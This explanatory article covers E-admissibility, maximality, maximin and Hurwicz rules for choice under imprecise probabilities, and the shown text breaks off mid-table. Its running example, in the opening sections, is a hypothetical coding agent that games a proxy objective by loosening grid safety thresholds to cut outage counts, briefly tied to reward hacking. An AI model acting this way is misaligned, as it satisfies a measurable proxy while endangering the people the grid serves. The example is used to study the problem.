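# E-admissibility and maximality: choice rules that return a set of permissible actions

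## Acting on an uncertain objective, and the problem of setting the pessimism weight

E-admissibility and maximality are decision rules for an agent that cannot defend any single assignment of probabilities. They compare the available actions under a set of reasonable probability assignments, rule some out and permit the rest, whereas most decision rules rank the actions and name a best one. E-admissibility permits an action that is best under at least one assignment in the set. Maximality permits an action unless some single alternative beats it under every assignment in the set. The usual references are the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi for E-admissibility, and the statistician Peter Walley for maximality.

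The probabilities may concern the world, as with a coin of unknown bias, or they may concern the objective. An agent can know exactly what an action will do and still not know whether it should bring that about. Software agents are often in this position because the people who build them can rarely write down everything they want.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The builders instead supply a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the one they have in mind. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of large AI models build their proxies from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check answers. A proxy is faulty if it ranks any two outputs differently from the true objective. The fault is hard to see early in training, because higher scores still go with higher quality. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards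 unfamiliar outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

How much harm comes from optimising a proxy depends on its errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an error, and optimisation considers only options with very high scores. If huge errors are common enough relative to huge true values, most of those options score highly because of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless, and then harmful, as the tail of the error distribution gets heavier. Some proxies stay informative even at the highest scores, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) puts them in a separate category.

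*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more alarming result under narrower conditions. It considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and it gives a lower bound on how much information about the true objective the proxy must carry to keep results above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two quantities. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, and the other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list, since any one of them may be unattainable. For a coding agent inside a company, the paper suggests terabytes for a single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation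 within clusters of outcomes and none between them, and the paper leaves realistic generalisation to future work. The result is therefore a warning about fixed proxies and very capable agents, not a forecast of what any particular system will do.

In the running example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which trip when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. If the agent had done nothing, the utility would still have the grid it has today.

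Marklund and colleagues see two remedies, which are to limit the agent's capabilities or to let it keep learning what the designer wants, partly by asking. A related response is to treat the proxy as one of several candidate objectives. The agent then keeps a list of value hypotheses, each of which assigns a value to every action, along with a probability distribution over the list, called a weighting.

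*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing people cannot shrink the list to a single objective, however much data the agent has. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how the person plans, and any behaviour is consistent with any set of wants under some way of planning. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because someone who pursues a goal competently and someone who pursues the opposite goal perversely can behave identically, and the two explanations are about equally complex. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption about how people reason or what they value, which observation alone cannot supply. Admitting every conceivable objective is not a safe alternative. The paper cites an earlier theorem that every policy would then have some objective under which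 it falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Somebody therefore has to use judgement to draw up a limited list.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose the grid agent has three options. Action A loosens the thresholds across the whole network, action B loosens them on a few lines, and O does nothing. Under hypothesis 1, the proxy of fewer outages matches what the utility company wants. Under hypothesis 2, the proxy fails to count the loss of protection as a harm. The numbers are invented, and the current grid is assigned a value of zero. The weight on hypothesis 2 is q.

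| Action | Value under hypothesis 1 (proxy right) | Value under hypothesis 2 (proxy misses a harm) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −6 | 10 − 16q |
| B | 3 | −1 | 3 − 4q |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is a compromise action, tolerable under both hypotheses and best under neither.

The expected value of an action is the sum of its values under each hypothesis, each multiplied by the weight on that hypothesis. For A, this is 10 × (1 − q) − 6 × q, or 10 − 16q. An agent that maximises expected value picks A when q is below 7/12, B when q is between 7/12 and 3/4, and O when q is above 3/4. These thresholds hold only if a point of value under hypothesis 1 is worth the same as a point under hypothesis 2.

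The rule requires a value for q but provides no way to set it. Sinn (1980), writing in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, objected that the standard theory of subjective probability requires people to assess probabilities and then maximise, without specifying which probabilities to assess. He proposed equal weights under complete ignorance. With two hypotheses, q is then 1/2 and the agent picks A. But suppose an engineer notices that "the proxy misses a harm" covers two different harms, and lists them separately with the same values. Equal weights now put 2/3 on harm of some kind, and the agent picks B. With four separate harms, the figure is 4/5 and the agent does nothing. The agent's choice changes with how the hypotheses are listed, even though the grid is the same in all three cases.

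In its simplest form, maximin needs no q. The agent chooses the action whose worst value is highest. The worst values here are −6, −1 and 0, so the agent chooses O. In the more general form, which uses a set of weightings, the agent finds each action's lowest expected value across the set and chooses the action for which it is highest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, likens this to a game against nature, with nature choosing the probabilities to hurt the player. The drawback is that simple maximin would still choose O if the 10 in the table were raised to 10,000, or if B's possible loss were reduced to a hundredth of a point.

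Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed a way between the extremes in 1951. He was thinking of decisions for which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. His rule scores each action by a weighted mixture of its worst and best cases:

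score = a × worst + (1 − a) × best

The pessimism weight a is the weight on the worst case, though some texts use a for the weight on the best case instead. At a = 1 the rule is maximin, and at a = 0 it ranks actions by their best case alone. For the grid agent, A scores 10 − 16a, B scores 3 − 4a and O scores 0. The agent therefore chooses A when a is below 7/12, B when a is between 7/12 and 3/4, and O when a is above 3/4.

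The thresholds for the pessimism weight a match those for q only because A and B both have their worst outcomes under hypothesis 2. The two numbers mean different things. For example, a safety measure worth −2 if the proxy is right and 4 if it misses a harm has an expected value that rises with q, but a Hurwicz score that falls as a rises.

### The knob problem

At a = 0.55, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, so the agent chooses A and loosens thresholds across the whole network. At a = 0.6, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, so it chooses B and touches only a few lines. Raising a by 0.05 therefore cuts the potential loss from 6 to 1, yet nothing about the grid, the proxy or the two hypotheses determines what a should be. This is the knob problem. Setting a to one half, as is common, does not avoid it, because that choice selects A and somebody still has to justify the midpoint as the right degree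 of caution.

Axioms do not fix the pessimism weight either. Some theorems show that a chooser whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if applying a rule of this family with some weights. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) proves one such theorem, and its proof also shows how to find the weights. The weight on the best case is the sure value that the chooser ranks equal to an option worth 1 at its best and 0 otherwise. A designer who is indifferent between that option and a sure 0.4 therefore has a pessimism weight of 0.6, and the rule selects B. This method works only if the designer already has such a preference. It also cannot settle a disagreement among three colleagues who answer 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which lead to O, B and A respectively.

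Refinements of the Hurwicz score tend to add parameters. The Hurwicz score ignores everything between the best and worst cases, so with three or more hypotheses it can rate two actions equal even though one is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under one of them. The generalised criterion fixes this by giving a weight to each rank from worst to best, which leaves three numbers to choose when there are four hypotheses. Another variant mixes the worst case with the average. Taking the average at q = 1/2, A scores 2 − 8a and B scores 1 − 2a, so the agent chooses A when a is below 1/6, B when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and O when it is above 1/2. Both a and q now need to be set, and at a = 0.55 the agent chooses O, whereas it chose A under the original mixture.

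One can reasonably defend the pessimism weight a as an attitude, like a taste for risk, which nobody expects a payoff table to supply. I don't think this defence is evasive when people are deciding about their own money.

This answer is weaker when an agent acts on behalf of others, because people who failed to write down their full objective must now also supply an exact degree of caution.

### Admitting a range of weightings

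Another response is to replace the single number with a credal set, the set of all weightings that the agent considers reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent. For the grid agent, the set might contain every q from 0.3 to 0.7.

One reason to allow a range is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed both get a probability of 0.5 for heads. A credal set can distinguish them by assigning only 0.5 to the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 to the second. Similarly, a q of 0.5 could reflect a long audit of past proxy failures or mere ignorance. Defenders of precise probabilities correctly reply that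 the difference shows up later, because a well-supported probability changes less when new evidence arrives. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't justify preferring a bet on the first coin today.

Disagreement is another reason. If one engineer puts q at 0.3 and another at 0.7, neither holds the average view of 0.5. Averaging can also lose points of agreement. If two experts both regard a pair of events as independent, their averaged probabilities will generally make the events dependent. Sometimes the evidence also does not support an exact probability. Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a clear-headed person may judge a numerically exact probability "unwarranted and arbitrary". Troffaes gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. The best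 bet changes at 2/5 and again at 2/3, so choosing a single probability from the range settles the bet arbitrarily.

Different values of q can favor different actions. If q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the grid agent can discard O, because B has an expected value of at least 0.2 throughout the range. It cannot choose between A and B this way, since A is better below 7/12 and B is better above it. Maximin would choose B by looking only at q = 0.7. E-admissibility and maximality both permit A and B, and neither requires a pessimism weight, but a human or a default such as doing nothing must then settle what the agent does. It is unclear whether this removes the judgment needed to set the weight or moves it to the choice of the range's endpoints and to whoever, or whatever, makes the final choice.

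## The two rules: definitions, a worked example and how the sets are computed

### Where the rules come from

Troffaes traces E-admissibility to a passage in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture that Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published in 1952 (reprinted 1992). The lecture summarises and generalises Abraham Wald's decision theory. Levi turned E-admissibility into a theory of rational choice, which he first stated in the article *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and developed in the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980).

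Maximality came from social choice theory, which studies how a group can choose when its members rank the options differently. The economist Amartya Sen used the word "maximal" there in 1970, and Walley brought it into the theory of imprecise probabilities in 1991. Levi (1999) gives this history in a footnote to *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. In another footnote, he admits that his 1980 book allowed maximality in certain special cases. He dropped this exception after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, and from then on insisted that a rational agent may choose only E-admissible actions.

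### Suspending judgement between weightings

There are two reasons to describe an agent with a set of weightings instead of one. The agent may have a single weighting that nobody has measured exactly, or she may have concluded that the evidence supports no single weighting. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls the first condition imprecision and the second indeterminacy. His opponents, whom he calls strict Bayesians, recognise only imprecision. They treat the set as a list of guesses about one unknown weighting, and hold that a rational agent should make every decision as if she were using that weighting.

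Levi tests the distinction on an urn described by Daniel Ellsberg, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent chooses between winning $100 if a red ball is drawn and winning $100 if a black one is drawn. She then chooses separately between $100 on red or yellow and $100 on black or yellow. Suppose she bets on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Let b be the probability of black, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is worth $33.33 and the bet on black 100b dollars, so strictly preferring red requires b to be below 1/3. In the second choice, her bet is worth $66.67 and the alternative 100(1 − b) dollars, so strictly preferring her bet requires b to be above 1/3, and no value of b supports both preferences.

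A strict Bayesian therefore regards the pair of choices as a mistake. Levi disagrees, because each choice is best under some admitted value of b and he sees "not the slightest obligation" to use the same value in both. The urn example doesn't refute the strict Bayesian, but it shows that the two readings of a credal set permit different behaviour, so an agent's designer has to know which one she means.

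Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues that an agent torn between q = 0.2 and q = 0.7 does not suspend judgement by putting a probability on each. He credits the argument to the statistician L. J. Savage. If the agent gives probability x to 0.2 and 1 − x to 0.7, her overall probability for hypothesis 2 is 0.2x + 0.7(1 − x), which is 0.45 when x is one half. She now holds one precise weighting, and she had to supply x to get it. Levi concludes that a weighting, unlike a claim about the grid, cannot be true or false. Someone who thinks that the evidence always fixes one correct weighting will reject this conclusion, but must still say where x comes from.

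Levi models the choice as a joint decision by two people who agree about what the outcomes are worth but disagree about how probable they are. Neither can insist on her own probabilities without begging the question, so they retreat to a shared position in which they may use either set of probabilities to compare the options. On Levi's account, an agent in this position must choose an E-admissible action and may choose any of them. This permission does not imply that the actions are equally good.

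### One weighting for all rivals, or one for each

E_w(a) denotes the expected value of action a under weighting w. The two definitions contain the same inequality and differ only in the order of the words "there is" and "for every".

- Action a is **E-admissible** if there is a weighting w in the credal set such that, for every available action b, E_w(a) ≥ E_w(b).
- Action a is **maximal** if, for every available action b, there is a weighting w in the credal set such that E_w(a) ≥ E_w(b).

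E-admissibility requires a single weighting under which *a* does at least as well as every rival. Under maximality, the weighting may depend on the rival, as Denœux (2019) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*. If the rivals are *b* and *c*, it is enough that *a* does at least as well as *b* under one weighting and at least as well as *c* under another.

School exams can illustrate the difference if each exam stands for a weighting and each pupil for an action. A pupil is E-admissible if they came top, perhaps jointly, in at least one exam. A pupil is maximal if no single classmate beat them in every exam. A pupil who always came second, but not always behind the same classmate, is therefore maximal but not E-admissible.

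Maximality compares actions in pairs because Walley derives it from the prices an agent would pay to swap one action for another. She strictly prefers b to a if she would pay something to swap a for b. On Walley's account, the most she would pay is the lowest expected value of the difference b − a over the credal set. If that figure is positive, b has the higher expected value under every weighting, and she discards a. The actions that survive all such comparisons are maximal. Levi starts from the weightings themselves and sees no reason to choose an action that is best under none of them, even if it survives every pairwise comparison.

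Troffaes first removes any action if some rival does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. This matters when a weighting can give a hypothesis zero weight. Suppose q could be 0, and the grid agent had another action worth 10 under hypothesis 1 and −7 under hypothesis 2. At q = 0 this action would tie with A and count as best, even though A is never worse and sometimes better. When every weighting gives every hypothesis some weight, such ties cannot occur and the step changes nothing.

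### The grid agent with q from 0.2 to 0.7

Now suppose the engineers admit every q from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected values are 10 − 16q for A, 3 − 4q for B and 0 for O.

| Action | Expected value at q = 0.2 | Expected value at q = 0.7 | Where in the range it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (loosen everywhere) | 6.8 | −1.2 | 0.2 to 7/12 |
| B (loosen a few lines) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 7/12 to 0.7 |
| O (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | nowhere |

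A and B are each best over part of the range, so both are E-admissible. O is best only when q is at least 3/4, which the engineers have ruled out, so it is not E-admissible.

For maximality the agent compares the actions two at a time. It discards O because B is worth more than zero under every weighting in the range. In Walley's terms, the agent would give up as much as 0.2 points to swap doing nothing for loosening a few lines. A − B is 7 − 12q, which falls from 4.6 to −1.4 across the range, so neither A nor B eliminates the other. A beats O at the low end of the range and loses to it at the high end, so O does not eliminate A either.

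Both rules therefore return the permissible set {A, B}, whereas maximin again returns B alone. The set-valued rules narrow the agent's options to loosening some thresholds, but they don't specify how many. On this grid, that number determines whether a catastrophic blackout becomes a little or a lot more likely.

The difference between the rules is easy to see on a graph of expected value against q, where each action is a straight line. An action is E-admissible if its line is highest, or tied for highest, at some q between 0.2 and 0.7. An action is maximal if no other single line is above its line over that whole range.

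### How the rules nest

Interval dominance is a cruder rule than E-admissibility or maximality. It uses only each action's lowest and highest expected values, and discards an action if some rival's lowest value is above that action's highest. In the grid example it discards O, whose highest value of 0 is below B's lowest of 0.2, and keeps A and B. It usually discards fewer actions than maximality does, because the values it compares can come from different weightings. Two actions' intervals can therefore overlap even when one action has the higher expected value under every weighting.

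Troffaes gives short proofs that every E-admissible action is maximal and that every maximal action is also permissible under interval dominance.

Suppose a is E-admissible, and let w be a weighting under which it is best. No other action has a higher expected value than a under w, so none has a higher expected value than a under every weighting. Therefore a is maximal.

Interval dominance never discards a maximal action. If it discards an action a, then some other action's lowest expected value exceeds a's highest. That other action therefore has a higher expected value than a under every weighting, so a is not maximal.

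Maximin choices are also maximal. Let a be the action with the highest lowest value, and suppose that some rival b beats it under every weighting. Then b beats a even under the weighting where b does worst, so b's lowest value is above a's value there, which is at least a's lowest value. This contradicts the assumption that a has the highest lowest value.

No such argument connects maximin with E-admissibility. Troffaes shows this with six bets on the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7.

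| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | all three rules |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | all three rules |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | all three rules |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | interval dominance and maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance only |

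Interval dominance removes only bet 4, which is never worth more than 2.30, while bet 5 is always worth 2.35. It keeps bet 6 because that bet's highest value is well above 2.35. Maximality removes bet 6 because bet 1 is worth more whenever the chance of heads is below 0.75. Bet 5 is the maximin choice and is maximal, but it is not E-admissible, because for each possible chance of heads at least one other bet is worth 2.40 or more.

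The optimistic counterpart of maximin, by contrast, always picks an E-admissible action. It chooses the action with the highest expected value anywhere in the credal set, here bet 2, and no other action can have a higher expected value at the weighting where the chosen action reaches that maximum. Levi's stricter rule therefore always permits the most optimistic choice but sometimes rules out the most cautious one. This is uncomfortable for a designer whose main worry is a catastrophic blackout.

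E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two actions, but they can differ when there are three or more. With two actions, each has a single rival, so a weighting under which an action does at least as well as that rival is also one under which it does at least as well as every rival.

### What happens when the credal set shrinks

Removing weightings from the credal set can remove actions from the permissible set but cannot add any. Under E-admissibility, an action that is best under some weighting in the smaller set is also best under that weighting in the larger one. Under maximality, a rival that beats an action under every weighting in the larger set also beats it under every weighting in the smaller one. Adding weightings therefore never removes a permissible action, a fact that Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) use in *Decision-making with E-admissibility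 given a finite assessment of choices*. An agent that wants to reject only what its information forces it to reject should keep the largest credal set consistent with that information.

For the grid agent, narrowing the range to 0.2–0.5 leaves only A, and narrowing it to 0.6–0.7 leaves only B. Widening it to 0.2–0.8 brings back O. If the credal set contains only one weighting, both rules reduce to maximising expected value.

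Maximin lacks this property. With q between 0.2 and 0.7, it picks B and rejects A. Suppose the engineers audit past proxy failures and narrow the range to 0.2–0.5. The lowest values are now 2 for A and 1 for B, so maximin switches to A. The switch is rational because the agent has better information, but it means that a human overseer could not treat a maximin rejection as final. She can treat a rejection as final under either set-valued rule, provided that the list of actions stays the same and later evidence only narrows the range.

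### Computing the permissible set

With two hypotheses, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Each action's expected value is a straight line in q, so the difference between two actions' expected values is lowest at one end of the range. Computing six differences at both ends determines which of the grid agent's actions are maximal.

| Lowest value of row minus column | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|
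| A | – | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| B | −4.6 | – | 0.2 |
| O | −6.8 | −2.2 | – |

A positive entry means the row's action beats the column's action under every probability distribution in the set. The only positive entry is 0.2, in O's column, so O is eliminated.

With more hypotheses, finding each entry means solving a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns. Standard software can do this. The unknowns are the weights on the hypotheses, and the constraints are whatever the agent has accepted about them, such as "hypothesis 2 has a weight of at least 0.2". For n actions there are n² − n ordered pairs, each requiring one linear program. Interval dominance needs only 2n linear programs, two per action, for its lowest and highest values.

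E-admissibility needs a different test, because pairwise results cannot show that a single weighting makes an action at least as good as all its rivals. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, fix an action and look for a weighting in the credal set under which it is best. The condition "a does at least as well as b" is a linear constraint on the weights, so the search is one linear program with an extra constraint for each rival. To get an answer from the software, they let the weights sum to a variable z, cap z at 1 and maximise it. The action is E-admissible exactly when z reaches 1. Testing all n actions takes n programs.

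The grid agent's three programs can be solved by hand. For A to be best, q must be at most 7/12 (to do at least as well as B) and at most 5/8 (to do at least as well as O). Values from 0.2 to 7/12 satisfy both conditions, so A passes. For B, q must be at least 7/12 and at most 3/4. Values from 7/12 to 0.7 satisfy both, so B passes. For O, q must be at least 5/8 and at least 3/4, so O fails because q is at most 0.7.

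Denœux gives a variant that also measures how far an action is from being E-admissible. He allows the action to fall short of each rival by some amount and minimises the total shortfall. If the minimum is zero, the action is E-admissible. He advises running the tests that need less computation first. This is safe because, by the nesting result, an action that fails interval dominance or maximality cannot be E-admissible.

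In his own example, an investor chooses among five stocks under three economic scenarios. Based on the evidence, the first scenario has a probability of at least 0.4 and the third has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. One stock is eliminated immediately because another matches or beats it in every scenario. Interval dominance removes none of the other four. Twelve pairwise comparisons show that the second stock beats the third and fourth under every probability distribution the evidence allows, which leaves the first and second. Two linear programs confirm that both are E-admissible. The first stock, for instance, is best when the scenarios have probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4.

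Denœux describes E-admissibility as requiring much more computation than maximality. This is because his credal sets have a special form, for which a short formula gives the lowest expected value of any difference, so maximality needs no linear programs. For credal sets without such a formula, E-admissibility requires n large linear programs, while maximality requires n² − n small ones.

These differences matter when there are many actions. With 1,000 actions, interval dominance takes 2,000 small programs and maximality takes 999,000. E-admissibility takes 1,000, but each has a constraint for every action in addition to those that describe the credal set. If interval dominance first cuts the 1,000 actions to 50, the pairwise test for maximality needs only 2,450 programs. The discarded actions can be left out of this test because whatever beat them also beats any action they would have beaten.

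If the agent may choose by lottery among its actions, the two rules coincide, but the amount of computation can grow very large. Troffaes calculates that finding every E-admissible lottery may take as many as n! programs, which is 3,628,800 for ten actions. The bound is that high only if all ten actions are E-admissible, and it falls to 13 if just three are. An agent that wants only one good action can ignore lotteries, since Utkin and Augustin show that under any given weighting some single action does as well as the best lottery.

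The 2005 method assumes that the agent's information consists of bounds on probabilities or expected values, but people may find it easier to say which actions they would refuse. Decadt and colleagues start from such refusals. Suppose an engineer says that she would reject B if A, B and O were all available. They take this to mean that A or O is better than B, so q is below 7/12 or above 3/4, and the credal set has a gap between those values. Their algorithm checks each piece of the set separately for a weighting under which the action in question is best, and stops when it finds one. Ten statements, each rejecting one action in favour of two others, can produce 1,024 pieces to check for every action.

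All these methods need a finite list of actions with a value for each one under each hypothesis. A coding agent's possible edits to the grid software don't form such a list, so a person or another program must first draw up a shortlist. Both rules compare an action only with the others on the list. Adding an action never makes a discarded one permissible, but leaving one out can. If the grid agent's shortlist omits B (loosening only a few lines), O (doing nothing) becomes permissible, because it beats loosening every threshold once q is above 5/8. So although neither rule has a pessimism weight, whether the agent may leave the grid alone depends on whether the shortlist includes B.

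## Where the two rules disagree: compromise actions

The two rules disagree only about actions that are not best under any admitted weighting but that no single rival beats under every admitted weighting. Compromise actions are often like this. The standard example comes from Seidenfeld, and *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses it to compare the rules. Option F pays 1 if some event occurs, option G pays 1 if it doesn't, and option C pays 0.4 either way. The agent admits every probability p of the event from 0.25 to 0.75.

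| Option | Expected value | Lowest | Highest | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | p | 0.25 | 0.75 | rejects | permits | permits |
| G | 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.75 | rejects | permits | permits |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | chooses | permits | rejects |

C is never best, because either F or G is always worth at least 0.5. But C is worth more than F when p is below 0.4 and more than G when p is above 0.6, so neither beats it across the whole range of p, and maximality permits it. E-admissibility rejects only C, which is the one option that maximin chooses. *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2009) reports that Levi called an option like C "second worst".

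Bet 5 in Troffaes's coin example is in the same position as C.

Both rules have permitted the grid agent's compromise so far, but only because its possible loss is small. Suppose that loosening the thresholds on a few lines (B) would lose 2 points under hypothesis 2 instead of 1. B is then worth 3 − 5q. It beats doing nothing (O) when q is below 0.6, and it beats loosening every threshold (A) when q is above 7/11, or about 0.64. No value of q satisfies both conditions, so with q between 0.2 and 0.7, E-admissibility permits only A and O, while maximality permits all three actions. E-admissibility excludes B once its possible loss exceeds 1.8 points. At q = 5/8, where A and O are both worth zero, B is also worth zero if its loss is 1.8, and less if its loss is greater.

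### Lotteries over actions

The main argument for rejecting such compromises is that an agent with a coin can do better. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between F and G, its expected value is 0.5 whatever p is, which beats C's 0.4. Troffaes makes the same argument against bet 5. Choosing bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 gives these expected payoffs:

- on heads, 1/5 × 0 + 4/5 × 3 = 2.4
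- on tails, 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 2 = 2.4

Bet 5 pays 2.35 in both cases.

For the grid agent, the corresponding lottery loosens every threshold with probability 0.32 and otherwise does nothing. The lottery is worth 3.2 under hypothesis 1 and −1.92 under hypothesis 2, while the lower-value version of B is worth 3 and −2. The lottery is worth more under each hypothesis, so the argument doesn't depend on how many points under one hypothesis are worth a point under the other.

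These examples are instances of a general result. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options when the agent may choose any lottery over its actions, and Schervish and colleagues gave a different proof. The credal set must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of any two weightings it contains.

Every E-admissible option is maximal, so it remains to show that every maximal option is E-admissible. For a finite list of actions, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem.

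1. Suppose that a is not E-admissible. Then under every weighting in the credal set, some action has a higher expected value than a.
2. Imagine a game in which the agent picks a lottery L, an opponent picks a weighting w from the credal set, and the agent scores E_w(L) − E_w(a).
3. If the opponent has to pick first, the agent can always reply with an action that gives a positive score. Because the credal set is closed, the opponent cannot push this score arbitrarily close to zero.
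4. The score is linear in the lottery and in the weighting, and both players choose from closed convex sets. The minimax theorem says that in such a game the agent can guarantee as much by picking first as by picking second.
5. So a single lottery has a positive score against every weighting. It beats a throughout the credal set, and a is not maximal.

Schervish and colleagues also show that the winning lottery can be built from E-admissible actions alone. Troffaes points out that no lottery beats an E-admissible action under every weighting. Under the weighting that makes the action best, a lottery's value is an average of values no higher than the action's own.

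Lotteries also remove the conflict between E-admissibility and maximin. A maximin choice is always maximal, so when lotteries are available and the credal set is closed and convex, it is also E-admissible. In Seidenfeld's example, the maximin choice is then the fair coin toss, which guarantees an expected value of 0.5.

### Whether the credal set includes mixtures

Whether the set of weightings is convex can affect E-admissibility but not maximality. The difference between two actions' expected values changes linearly between weightings, so a rival with the higher expected value at two weightings also has the higher expected value at every mixture of them.

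Suppose C pays 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the agent admits every p from 0.25 to 0.75, C is E-admissible, because it is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent admits only the two endpoints, C is not E-admissible, because G is worth 0.75 at one and F is worth 0.75 at the other. The lottery argument doesn't support rejecting C here, because any lottery between F and G is worth 0.5 or less at one endpoint or both, so none beats C at both. C would therefore remain maximal even if every such lottery were available.

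A designer faces this choice when she gives an agent a list of value hypotheses. Suppose she tells the grid agent that either the proxy is right or it misses a harm, and the agent admits only q = 0 and q = 1. With the original values, A is best at q = 0 and O is best at q = 1. B is best at neither, so E-admissibility rejects it even though its possible loss is only 1 point. A compromise action is by definition best under no value hypothesis, so E-admissibility applied to a list without mixtures rejects every compromise action, however good. If the agent also admits the mixtures, E-admissibility permits B, because B is best when q is between 7/12 and 3/4.

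In this case the designer has a good reason to admit mixtures. Setting q to 0 or 1 means being certain which objective is correct. An agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true has no grounds for treating certainty as the only reasonable opinion.

The case for mixtures is weaker when the credal set contains the complete opinions of different people. Seidenfeld and colleagues give the example of two medical experts who agree that a patient's allergy has nothing to do with the weather. The first puts the chance of the allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sunshine at 0.2, and the second puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. The first expert prefers treatment 1 and the second prefers treatment 2. A third plan uses treatment 1 if the day is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, with a small fee for checking the weather. Both experts consider this plan inferior. But if the agent averages their opinions,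 the chance of the allergy is 0.5 overall and 0.56 on a sunny day, because sunshine now counts as evidence that the second expert is right. Under the averaged opinion, the third plan is best. A convex credal set therefore permits a plan that neither expert would choose and that pays for information both consider irrelevant.

Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that credal sets may have any shape, though they acknowledge that Levi sees the example differently. Levi's original definition of E-admissibility required credal sets to be convex, as Decadt and colleagues note when they drop the requirement. Their method of learning from refusals gives another reason to drop it. With B's original values, the engineer's refusal of B left a gap in the credal set. Making the set convex by adding all the mixtures would fill this gap and permit B again despite her refusal.

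Whether to admit mixtures is a yes-or-no choice, so it can't be adjusted as finely as a pessimism weight. But the table of actions and values doesn't determine which choice to make, and for the grid agent whose list contains only unmixed actions, that choice determines whether any moderate action is permissible.

### What pairwise comparisons cannot express

The engineer's refusal also shows a limit of maximality. She would accept A or O but not B, perhaps because she thinks partly loosened thresholds are pointless if the proxy is right and dangerous if it isn't. With the original values, no credal set makes maximality return A and O without B. Maximality rejects B only if a single rival beats it under every weighting. If that rival is A, then q is always below 7/12, so A beats O as well. If it is O, then q is always above 3/4, so O also beats A.

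Seidenfeld and colleagues make a related point by raising C's payoff to 0.5 and again allowing the full range of p. In a choice between C and F alone, or between C and G alone, E-admissibility permits both options whether C pays 0.4 or 0.5. When all three are available, it rejects C at 0.4 but permits it at 0.5, because C then ties for best at p = 0.5. Under E-admissibility, then, knowing what an agent permits in every choice between two options is not enough to work out what it permits from three. Maximality, by contrast, permits an option from a longer list exactly when E-admissibility would permit it against each rival alone.

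C at 0.5 also tests what the agent believes, because E-admissibility permits it if and only if the credal set contains p = 0.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues extend this test to any finite number of states. For each weighting, they construct a short list of options that all tie under that weighting, one of which pays the same in every state. Under any other weighting, at least one option is no longer among the best, so E-admissibility permits the whole list only if the credal set contains the original weighting. Any two different credal sets therefore lead to different permissible sets in some decision. Under maximality they may not, since the pair 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same results as the whole range between them.

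One might suspect that this happens only because the pair is not convex. Schervish and colleagues show that it can happen with convex sets too, if part of the boundary is missing. They use three states and three actions:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
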